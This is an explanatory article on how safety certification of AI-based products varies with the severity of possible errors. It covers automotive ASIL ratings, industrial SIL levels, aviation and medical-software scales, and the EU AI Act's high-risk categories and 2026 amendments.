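# Certifying safety-critical AI: how required safety standards vary with the severity of possible errors, from automated driving to creative image tools

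## Certification, its bodies and the problem machine learning poses

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Aircraft, lifts and medical devices have been certified in some form for decades, and products that contain artificial intelligence now are too. What the maker has to show varies greatly between products, mainly because the consequences of an error differ.

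Driverless cars and creative image generators are at opposite ends of the range of error severity. A driverless car moves at speed past people who never agreed to share the street with it, and an error can kill one of them within seconds. An image generator turns a typed description into a picture. Its ordinary errors are a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in gibberish, and the user sees them and tries again. The generator can also do serious harm, for instance by producing a convincing photograph of a real person in a scene that never took place. But that harm usually arises when the tool does exactly what somebody asked, and it reaches the victim through other people who publish the picture or believe it.

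### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The resulting statement is a "declaration" if the maker issues it, and "certification" if it comes from an organisation that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who works under the maker's control counts as the maker.

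A product can hold a valid certificate and still be dangerous if the certificate's requirements leave out a danger. A certificate also applies only within its scope, so one for a car's brakes does not cover its steering. According to ISO/IEC, a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it, for example when the product stops meeting the requirements.

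Legislation usually states legal requirements broadly, for example that a machine must not endanger the people around it. Technical standards, written by committees of experts, supply the detail by setting out how to design, test or document something. ISO writes many of these standards but, as its *Conformity assessment* page explains, issues no certificates, so a firm that wants one has to go to a separate certification body. In the European Union, if a maker follows a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. Following the standard is voluntary. The EU's *Conformity assessment* guidance for businesses allows other technical solutions, but the maker must then give a fuller explanation in the product's documentation.

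Where the law requires an assessor, the assessor then compares the product and its paperwork with the requirements and grants or refuses the certificate. After that, the manufacturer signs its own declaration and attaches the CE mark. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines the mark as the manufacturer's own indication that the product meets the requirements, though it is easily mistaken for a laboratory's seal of approval.

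### Who vouches for the product

Under type approval, a public authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents before the manufacturer may sell any, and the approval covers every vehicle of the same type. The newest example is a UN regulation on automated driving systems, which take over the whole driving task. A UN forum of vehicle regulators approved it in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it requires driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027. Manufacturers like the treaty because its parties recognise one another's approvals, an advantage that the European Commission (2025) stressed in a legislative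 proposal.

For many other products the EU relies on notified bodies, which are organisations, often private companies, that EU states have designated to carry out third-party assessments. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, list competence and independence among the conditions for the role, and describe accreditation, a formal recognition of an assessor's competence, as the preferred proof. From 20 January 2027, for example, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess a camera unit that stops a robot arm when a worker steps too close, if the unit's safety function uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not make clear whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before sale, as Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*.

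On one of the routes that Locherer and colleagues describe, the notified body examines a specimen and its documentation, and the manufacturer is then responsible for every later copy. On another, the notified body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. Examining a specimen is much like type approval, except that the body making the decision can be a private firm under contract to the company whose product it judges. Legal scholars have criticized this arrangement.

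The United States has no type approval for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, sets minimum performance standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. ISO/IEC vocabulary calls this a declaration, though American law uses the word "certify". NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency itself certifies no vehicles. Manufacturers must by law exercise "reasonable care", and civil penalties can reach $27,168 per violation. In a notice on its enforcement policy, NHTSA (2020) took the position that the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own checks, so a manufacturer may certify a vehicle that could not undergo those tests, such as a car with no steering wheel or pedals for a test driver to use.

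The certifying body depends on the industry. Aircraft makers answer to state aviation authorities, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In Germany, the federal motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, grants vehicle type approvals. The best-known notified bodies are the German TÜV companies, such as TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, whose forerunners inspected steam boilers in the nineteenth century. Voluntary certifiers such as UL Solutions sell certificates that are not legally required but that a customer or insurer may want. The TÜV companies sell these too, so a TÜV certificate can be either a legal requirement for sale or a voluntary addition.

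A creative image generator ordinarily needs none of these bodies. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before sale only for systems it classes as high-risk.

### Risk, hazards and two ways to go wrong

A failure is an event in which a system does not meet its requirements. Severity is how bad the harm would be if a failure led to an accident. Risk combines severity with likelihood, so a remote chance of a death and a daily chance of a bruise may call for similar effort. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Engineers use severity, usually together with other factors, to derive an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development and checking must be.

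Many failures create no hazard. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car in the road ahead. A neural network detects vehicles in each camera image and passes the results to a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one image to the next. If the network misses the car once, it has failed, but the failure does no harm. The tracker drops the car after nine misses in a row, and a crash follows if the network also misses the car in the next five images.

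The cause of those misses matters to a certifier because different standards cover different causes. A camera may go dark because a wire has come loose. Car engineers handle such faults with self-tests and backup parts under ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard. But the network may also give a wrong answer when the camera works and the software is running exactly as installed. ISO 21448 covers this second problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, relays an example in which detection software misses someone on a skateboard because the rider moves faster than the walkers in the training data. A backup copy of the same software would not help, because it would miss the rider too.

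In Arizona on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the car's sensors had detected her for several seconds and no part had broken. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2, then alternated between the two for about a second. The label changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, unknown at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was heading.

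### The missing specification

In conventional safety engineering, engineers guard against errors by first writing requirements, which describe what the system should bring about in the world. From these they derive specifications for what the machine must do, and then they build it. Bloomfield and Rushby name three checks on the result. The specifications must be correct and complete with respect to the requirements, the finished system must be correct and complete with respect to the specifications, and any part of the system that doesn't stem from a requirement, such as the unused parts of a software library, must do no unacceptable harm. An accident investigator can then trace a requirement to the part of the design that should have met it.

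Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express the goal in a formula from the software engineers Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

If assumptions D about the surroundings hold, a machine that meets specification S will satisfy requirements R. In an automatic braking system, for example, R is that the car avoids collisions with pedestrians, and D includes the assumption that the pedestrians are visible. The machine consists of a trained detector that finds pedestrians in camera images and a conventional controller that brakes when a detected pedestrian is within a set distance.

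The controller is easy to certify. One sentence states its rule, an engineer can point to the code that carries it out, and a test on either side of the set distance shows whether the code is right. No such sentence exists for the detector. Its input is an image, a grid of perhaps millions of numbers, and a complete S would have to specify whether each possible grid shows a pedestrian. Locherer and colleagues call this lack of a specified relation between input and output the "semantic gap".

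It is hard to specify in ordinary language what counts as a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the Merriam-Webster definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. The white paper then considers "person" as closer to the real intent, but there are also people inside other cars and pictures of people on the sides of buses.

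Developers get around the difficulty with examples. They collect images in which the pedestrians are already marked, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers agree with the marks. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki argued that a training set is too limited to serve as a specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including those nobody has met yet. Dangerous situations are often rarer than harmless ones, so the training set may contain too few of them, and road conditions can change from those in the data. Good results on the training images prove little, because the network was adjusted to produce them.

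In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any training set would have contained such a scene.

Bennaceur and colleagues looked for such gaps in the braking example by generating scenes in a driving simulator. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel, and searched for cases in which the car failed to brake properly. It failed with small children, with pedestrians who crossed from left to right, and in bad weather. These failures could not be traced to faulty lines of code about children or about left and right, because the detector contains none. The team could respond by changing the system, rewriting the requirement or narrowing the assumptions. They treated extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions needed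 tighter limits, which in a real car would mean no automated driving in such fog. They do not claim to have found every failure, because the search covers only the kinds of variation that someone thought to include.

Partial specifications help a little. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay et al., 2017) suggests a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets the software reject some false alarms but doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that YOLO, a widely used object detector, still comes without any specification of its errors, and proposes a more ambitious method. Given a bound on how far the detector's output can be from the truth, the method corrects the output so that the controller stays safe within that bound. In experiments, the correction lengthened tasks by only 2.8%. However, the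 protection applies only while errors stay within the bound, and someone has to justify that bound for streets where the car has not yet driven.

ISO 26262 depends on engineers specifying each component completely. Salay and colleagues concluded in 2017 that this requirement would have to be relaxed for perception. An assessor must then judge the detector on its data, its test results and the safety case, which is the written argument connecting this evidence to the claim that the car is acceptably safe.

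## How the severity of a failure sets the required safety level

Before engineers build a safety-related product, they list the ways it could hurt someone, rate each one and convert the rating into an integrity level. The amount of evidence a safety case needs depends on this level. Cars, aircraft, factory equipment and medical devices each have their own scale. All of these scales include severity, though on the car industry's scale two other factors can offset it.

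### Finding the hazards

Analysts often begin with a hazard and operability study. They combine each function of the product with guide words such as "loss of function", "more than intended" or "incorrect direction", and work out what would happen. In 2018 NHTSA published such an analysis of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions and found 153 possible malfunctions, of which 113 could create a hazard. With the help of a second method, they reduced these to five hazards for the whole vehicle, such as steering too little and drifting off the road.

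McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two further techniques. A fault tree traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis traces each way a single component can fail to its effect on the system. The results of both techniques hold only for a particular use. A humanoid robot in a care home could injure a frail resident who moves unexpectedly, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

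The lane-centring study covered only faults in the electronics. For perception errors that occur when the equipment is working properly, ISO 21448 recommends the same classes as ISO 26262, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in AI-based driving. The same scale therefore applies to a loose camera wire and to a network that fails to recognise a skateboarder.

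### Rating a hazard in a car

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three counts.

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death).
- **Exposure** is the likelihood that the car is in the situation where the failure would be dangerous. It runs from E0 (incredible) through very low, low and medium probability to E4 (high probability), which typically means more than 10% of driving time.
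- **Controllability** is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), so a higher number means less control.

A lookup table in the standard turns the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut of adding up the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any number is zero, the event is labeled QM, for "quality management", and ordinary good engineering is enough. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only one leads to ASIL D, and half lead to QM. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists brake-light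 failures under ASIL B and the loss of the rear lights on both sides under ASIL A.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street. At 25 miles an hour the impact can kill, so the severity is S3. Cars in towns encounter pedestrians constantly, so the exposure is E4. If the car has no driver, nobody inside can take over, and the pedestrian has perhaps a second to jump clear, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the braking function has to meet ASIL D.

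If the same car has an attentive driver, the rating is C2, because most such drivers would see the pedestrian and brake. The sum drops to 9 and the level to ASIL C, although the crash would be just as deadly. A hazard that could kill can even be rated QM if the situation is rare and easy to control. NHTSA points out that this does not make the hazard any less severe.

The required safety level depends heavily on whether the driver is paying attention. For cars whose driver is supposed to keep watching the road, NHTSA rated the lane-centring hazards twice. It rated a sudden loss of lane centring ASIL B with an engaged driver and ASIL D with one who had stopped paying attention. The analysts included the second case because drivers reportedly misuse such systems. They cited one estimate that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to respond to an alert with the steering wheel, and others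 that refocusing on the road takes around ten seconds. For cars that need no driver, they found no clear guidance on controllability in ISO 26262 as it then stood, so they chose C3, the most cautious option.

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models rate hazards, also scores a set of fixed rules for comparison. Those rules instead assign C2 when there is no driver, which would put the driverless car in the pedestrian example at ASIL C. They matched the benchmark's reference levels poorly, scoring 0.171 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 0.261. The reference levels are probably this hard to reproduce because they depend on a good deal of judgement that the scenario descriptions don't contain.

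A US Federal Transit Administration study of automated features for city buses shows that the same failure can require different safety levels in different settings. Unwanted acceleration was an ASIL C hazard in adaptive cruise control, because the bus could hit a pedestrian at more than 30 miles an hour. In automated parking it was rated ASIL A, since the bus moves slowly and the driver has more time to react. Automatic emergency braking ranged from A to C. No system reached D, partly because professional bus drivers can handle a failure better than ordinary motorists. Most carmakers keep their ratings for similar systems confidential for competitive and liability reasons, so the study had to use published industry guidelines for its comparison with cars.

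Restricting where and how a vehicle operates can considerably lower the required safety level. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) analysed driverless delivery vans that take their route from sensors and computers installed in the depot. All eight hazards in the analysis end in a collision with a pedestrian. If the vans stay below 10 miles an hour and staff access to the driving area is restricted, the depot's obstacle sensing needs only QM. At 10 to 25 miles an hour, with people walking about freely, it needs ASIL C.

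Their ASIL B rating for the van's own obstacle detection is hard to accept in the fast, unrestricted case. They chose B even there because the van's automatic emergency braking still offers some control. But in their design, the emergency braking relies on a signal from the same obstacle detection, so it would be useless once the detection had failed. According to the Federal Transit Administration study, ISO 26262 lets analysts count a backup only if it is independent of the system they are rating.

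### The scales in other industries

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. To choose a level for a protective function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, engineers divide the accident rate without the function by the rate they can tolerate. If a tank would burst once in ten years and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years, the function has to cut the risk 5,000-fold. That falls under SIL 3, which covers reductions of 1,000 to 10,000 times, according to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

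For functions that work continuously, each safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. At the highest rate SIL 4 allows, one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, a single unit would run for more than 11,000 years on average before failing dangerously. Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa report in *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI* that European railways use the same hourly ranges, with SIL 1 and 2 for risks of injury and SIL 3 and 4 for risks of at least one death.

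In civil aviation, severity alone determines the development assurance level, or DAL. Regulators distinguish five classes of failure condition, from no safety effect up to catastrophic, which normally means the loss of the aircraft with many deaths. They also require failures with worse effects to be rarer. The software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for each level, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer has to verify that the software meets 30 of them. Level D has 26 and requires independent verification for two.

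IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. Under the version amended in 2015, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, then determine what injury could still result with safeguards outside the software in place. A program that calculates drug doses for a pump could cause a death, which would put it in class C. If a separate mechanical limit on the pump prevents dangerous doses, the class can be lower.

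The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published another scale in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that reads scans. The scale assigns a category based on how serious the patient's condition is and how doctors use the output. For a critical condition, software that treats or diagnoses is in category IV, software that drives clinical decisions is in III, and software that only informs them is in II. Each step down in seriousness, to "serious" and then "non-serious", lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I. A program that identifies which kind of acute stroke a patient is having is in category IV.

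| Scale | Level | When it applies | Number attached to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | QM | S + E + C is 6 or less, or one class is 0 | none |
| | ASIL A | S + E + C = 7 | none |
| | ASIL B | S + E + C = 8 | 10⁻⁷ hardware failures per hour |
| | ASIL C | S + E + C = 9 | 10⁻⁷ hardware failures per hour |
| | ASIL D | S + E + C = 10 | 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | SIL 1 | Risk must fall 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour |
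| | SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| | SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| | SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Aviation | DAL E | No safety effect | no target; 0 software objectives |
| | DAL D | Minor | 10⁻³ per flight hour; 26 objectives |
| | DAL C | Major | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour; 62 objectives |
| | DAL B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour; 69 objectives |
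| | DAL A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour; 71 objectives |
| IEC 62304 (medical software) | Class A | No unacceptable risk of injury | none |
| | Class B | Non-serious injury possible | none |
| | Class C | Serious injury or death possible | none |
| Software as a medical device | I | Informs care in a serious condition; informs or drives it in a non-serious one | none |
| | II | Informs care in a critical condition, drives it in a serious one, treats or diagnoses a non-serious one | none |
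| | III | Drives care in a critical condition, treats or diagnoses a serious one | none |
| | IV | Treats or diagnoses a critical condition | none |

A is the strictest safety level for aircraft but the most lenient for cars and medical software, so people who move between industries can easily misread a letter rating.

### What the numbers cover

The failure rates in the table are for hardware. A chip can wear out, or one of its logic gates can get stuck. Such faults occur at random, so engineers can count them and estimate a rate. The ILO Encyclopaedia contrasts these with systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification or design. A software bug is a systematic fault. It is present from the start and has the same effect whenever the same circumstances arise.

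Remedies that work for hardware are less useful for software. A second chip protects against the failure of the first, but Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams writing the same program were likely to make the same errors. Developers also cannot test software as exhaustively as hardware. Standards bodies have responded by regulating how developers work, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). For example, Hussain and colleagues show that the European railway software standard lists analysing a program while it runs as "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4.

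Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the standards apply their failure-rate targets only to random hardware faults, so reaching the SIL 4 target would not satisfy the standard's software requirements for a trained model. They also found a wide gap between that target and the error rates of models at the time. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas models for common classification tasks were wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand times. Models have improved since then.

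Those requirements are also difficult for a model to meet. The methods for building AI differ greatly from the ones that conventional standards recommend, so developers need other arguments for safety, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution. Adler and Klaes doubt that drawing up new lists of machine-learning methods for each SIL would solve this. The standards contain no measure of how effective the existing software methods are, so nobody could show that the new ones were equally good.

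Aviation regulators may eventually require failure targets for machine-learned models, as Pai (2025) expects in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. In the paper's example, a system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "no entry" signs and warns the pilots if they approach one. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, losing the warning counts only as a minor failure. After dividing the risk among the parts of the system, Pai allows the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

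That sounds far beyond a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten. But the detector examines 12 images of each sign and needs to find it in only six. It fails if it misses at least seven, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result is about 0.00005, a quarter of what Pai allows.

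The calculation assumes that errors on the 12 images are independent. But the camera takes all 12 within a few seconds, of the same sign in the same light, and a trained model always gives the same answer to the same image. Suppose the network recognises every sign except faded ones, and one sign in ten is faded. It still misses one image in ten on average, but the warning fails at 10% of signs, 500 times the permitted rate. An average error rate can therefore support a safety claim only together with evidence on how the errors cluster.

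### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

Every scale assumes some level of acceptable risk. ISO 26262 aims to remove "unreasonable" risk, which it defines as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition gives an assessor nothing to measure. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard also leaves the size of the risk implicit. Engineers rate the hazard, look up the ASIL and apply the corresponding measures, and the standard treats the remaining risk as reasonable. That procedure has worked for driver assistance. For driverless cars, somebody has to state the acceptable risk explicitly, and Schildbach considers the failure rates in ISO 26262 too high to serve as that standard. He regards them as goals for the development process and says that finished systems fail far less often.

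British safety law requires firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies. Alone, this rule could allow a dangerous product. A sign-reading system that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at reasonable cost, but it would still be unfit to drive a car. Regulators therefore also set a maximum risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most a member of the public should have to bear from an industrial activity, and treats risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

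French railways follow another principle, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Analysts of a conventional system therefore need to examine only how it differs from the reference system, as Hussain and colleagues explain. An innovative system needs a complete safety study. Much of AI counts as innovative because it takes over tasks that no machine did before.

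For such tasks, the natural comparison is with people. A "positive risk balance" means that automation causes less harm than the humans who now do the job. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars. The UN regulation similarly uses a competent human driver as its benchmark. Because a risk balance measures total harm, it can hide increased harm to a particular group. If driverless cars halved road deaths but hit small children more often than human drivers do, the balance would be positive, but many parents would still object. The simulated braking system that Bennaceur and colleagues tested had particular trouble with small children. Developers can reduce the problem by setting separate limits. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class, perhaps expressed as the average distance between crashes.

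Who makes these choices varies by industry. Aviation authorities publish the probability targets themselves. Under EU railway rules, the company that proposes a change decides whether it is significant enough to require the full risk procedure. The company must consider six criteria, including novelty and complexity, but the rules don't specify how to weigh them. In the car industry, the manufacturer's analysts choose the severity, exposure and controllability classes. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of their work, but the reviewer may be an employee from another department. The pedestrians who bear the risk can influence these choices only through the regulators and courts that may review the result.

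### Harms that the scales grade poorly

The scales rate one accident at a time. In ISO 26262, a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills a minibus full of passengers are both S3, the highest class. Exposure describes the driving of a single car, and analysts must disregard how many cars will have the system, so a braking function gets the same ASIL whether it is installed in ten cars or a million.

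The ASIL does not reflect whether failures are spread out or affect many cars at once. This matters little for random hardware faults. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year and the hardware just meets the ASIL D target, about four of them will have a dangerous failure each year, at different times and places. Software errors are not spread out in this way. McDermid and colleagues use the term "common mode failure" for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, for instance because they share a software design. If a city puts up a new type of roadworks barrier and the network misclassifies it as open road, every car in the fleet that meets the barrier that morning may make the same mistake.

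Under ISO 26262, a failure that causes only light or moderate injuries is rated S1 and cannot be assigned a level above ASIL B, whether it hurts ten people or ten million. The standard covers only physical injury and damage to health, so a failure that damages only property or a reputation is rated S0 and automatically gets QM (quality management). An image generator that draws nearly every doctor as a man and nearly every nurse as a woman injures nobody with any single picture. Any effect it has comes from millions of pictures together, and none of these scales measures that combined effect.

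Severity scales cannot rate an image generator's most serious harm, a fake photograph that a user asked for, because producing it is not a malfunction. McDermid and colleagues observe that developers of general-purpose AI have begun to grade their models' capabilities instead. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that they examined sets thresholds for four abilities, including helping to develop biological threats and automating cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues object that capability alone does not determine risk, since a model that can act autonomously might use that ability to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer.

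## How laws and certification bodies sort AI uses by consequence

The same model can draw cats or search scans for cancer, so the EU's AI Act sorts most systems by what people use them for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text, shows that the Act defines risk as engineers do. But a developer finds out its duties by looking up the intended use in the Act's lists, not by calculating the risk, because legislators have already decided which uses are dangerous.

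A list of high-risk uses, like the one in the EU AI Act, is predictable and leaves companies less room to argue about how their product is classified. Under ISO 26262, analysts can lower the safety level required of a braking function by judging the dangerous situation to be rare. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has no such option under the AI Act. But the list is coarse, because the high-risk category has no grades like SIL 1 to 4. The ranking software falls in the same category as software that keeps a city's water supply safe. A dangerous use that nobody thought of also stays off the list until the European Commission adds it.

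### The categories

The Act bans a few practices outright. One is social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unjustified treatment. Another is using AI to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has also covered certain systems that produce sexual deepfakes.

High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. A third group is subject only to transparency rules. Chatbot developers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and developers of image generators must ensure the output is marked as artificial. The Act places almost no requirements on the remaining systems, such as spam filters and computer opponents in video games. Developers of general-purpose models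 have separate duties that apply however the model is used.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the relevant law must require a third-party assessment of that product. Section A of the Act's first annex now lists eleven groups of products, including lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. A program that identifies the type of a stroke is itself a medical device, so it can meet the first condition without being a component of another product.

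Section B of the same annex covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Safety-related AI in these products also counts as high-risk, but almost none of the Act's requirements apply to it directly. Instead, the EU has to write corresponding requirements into each sector's laws. A driverless car therefore goes through vehicle type approval rather than the AI Act's conformity assessment.

The other route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Most of these uses threaten people's rights or livelihoods rather than their physical safety, so they would get the lowest rating on the car industry's severity scale.

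Some systems in these areas can be exempted from the high-risk category because they do only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A program that converts CVs to a common format could qualify, but systems that profile people, including those that evaluate job applicants, are always high-risk. The developer decides whether its system qualifies, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, developers must still state in the database which exemption they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons there. Authorities can request the full assessment, but rejected job applicants have no right to it.

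### What counts as a safety component

Under the original EU AI Act, a component qualified as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure could endanger people or property. The European Parliament and Council considered this definition too unclear and feared that it would make too many systems high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The developer determines that purpose. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation, efficiency, performance or quality control no longer qualify.

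A further paragraph limits this exclusion. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose. Two invented examples show how much this limit matters.

Suppose a lift uses a camera and a neural network to hold the doors open, as a convenience, for anyone hurrying towards them. If a separate light barrier reopens the doors whenever something is in the way, the network is not a safety component, because its failure only makes someone wait for the next lift. If the manufacturer removes the light barrier and relies on the camera, the same network is a safety component, even if it is still marketed as a convenience, because its failure could close the doors on a child.

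A program that adjusts the mixture of gas and air in a boiler to save fuel is a safety component unless an independent device shuts off the gas before the boiler becomes dangerous. Although improving performance is one of the excluded purposes, a mixture with too little air produces carbon monoxide, which can kill people.

Classifying either system requires working out what happens when it fails and whether an independent safeguard would catch the failure. The list was supposed to make this ordinary hazard analysis unnecessary. The manufacturer does the analysis first, and an authority may not look at it until after an accident. The narrowing also seems smaller than the long list of excluded purposes suggests, since it mainly removes systems whose failure would hurt nobody. It is less clear whether it removes convenience systems whose failure could damage only property, because the new paragraph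 refers to health and safety but not property.

The amendment also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### Machinery and the new dates

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B so that machine makers would not have to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. A camera unit that guards a robot arm may need a notified body's assessment from 20 January 2027, but the new AI requirements might not apply to it until about a year and a half later.

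The high-risk requirements were due to apply to listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in products a year later. The European Parliament and Council postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

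### Who does the assessing

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Start of the AI requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI in lifts, medical devices and other Section A products | Usually a notified body; the manufacturer, if the product law allows it and the manufacturer follows standards that cover every requirement | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation specifies | By 2 August 2028 |
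| AI in cars, aircraft and trains | The bodies responsible under the sector's own law | When the sector's law adopts them |
| Listed biometric systems | A notified body; or the developer, if it fully follows harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbots and image generators without a high-risk use | Nobody | Transparency duties only, from 2 August 2026 |

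For AI in Section A products, the assessment follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product has a high-risk AI component, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, it needs a notified body.

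Outside assessors review few of the listed uses. The amendment lists codes for the systems a notified body may assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems, and none to hiring, credit or education. A developer of hiring software checks its own quality system and documentation, then issues a declaration rather than a certificate.

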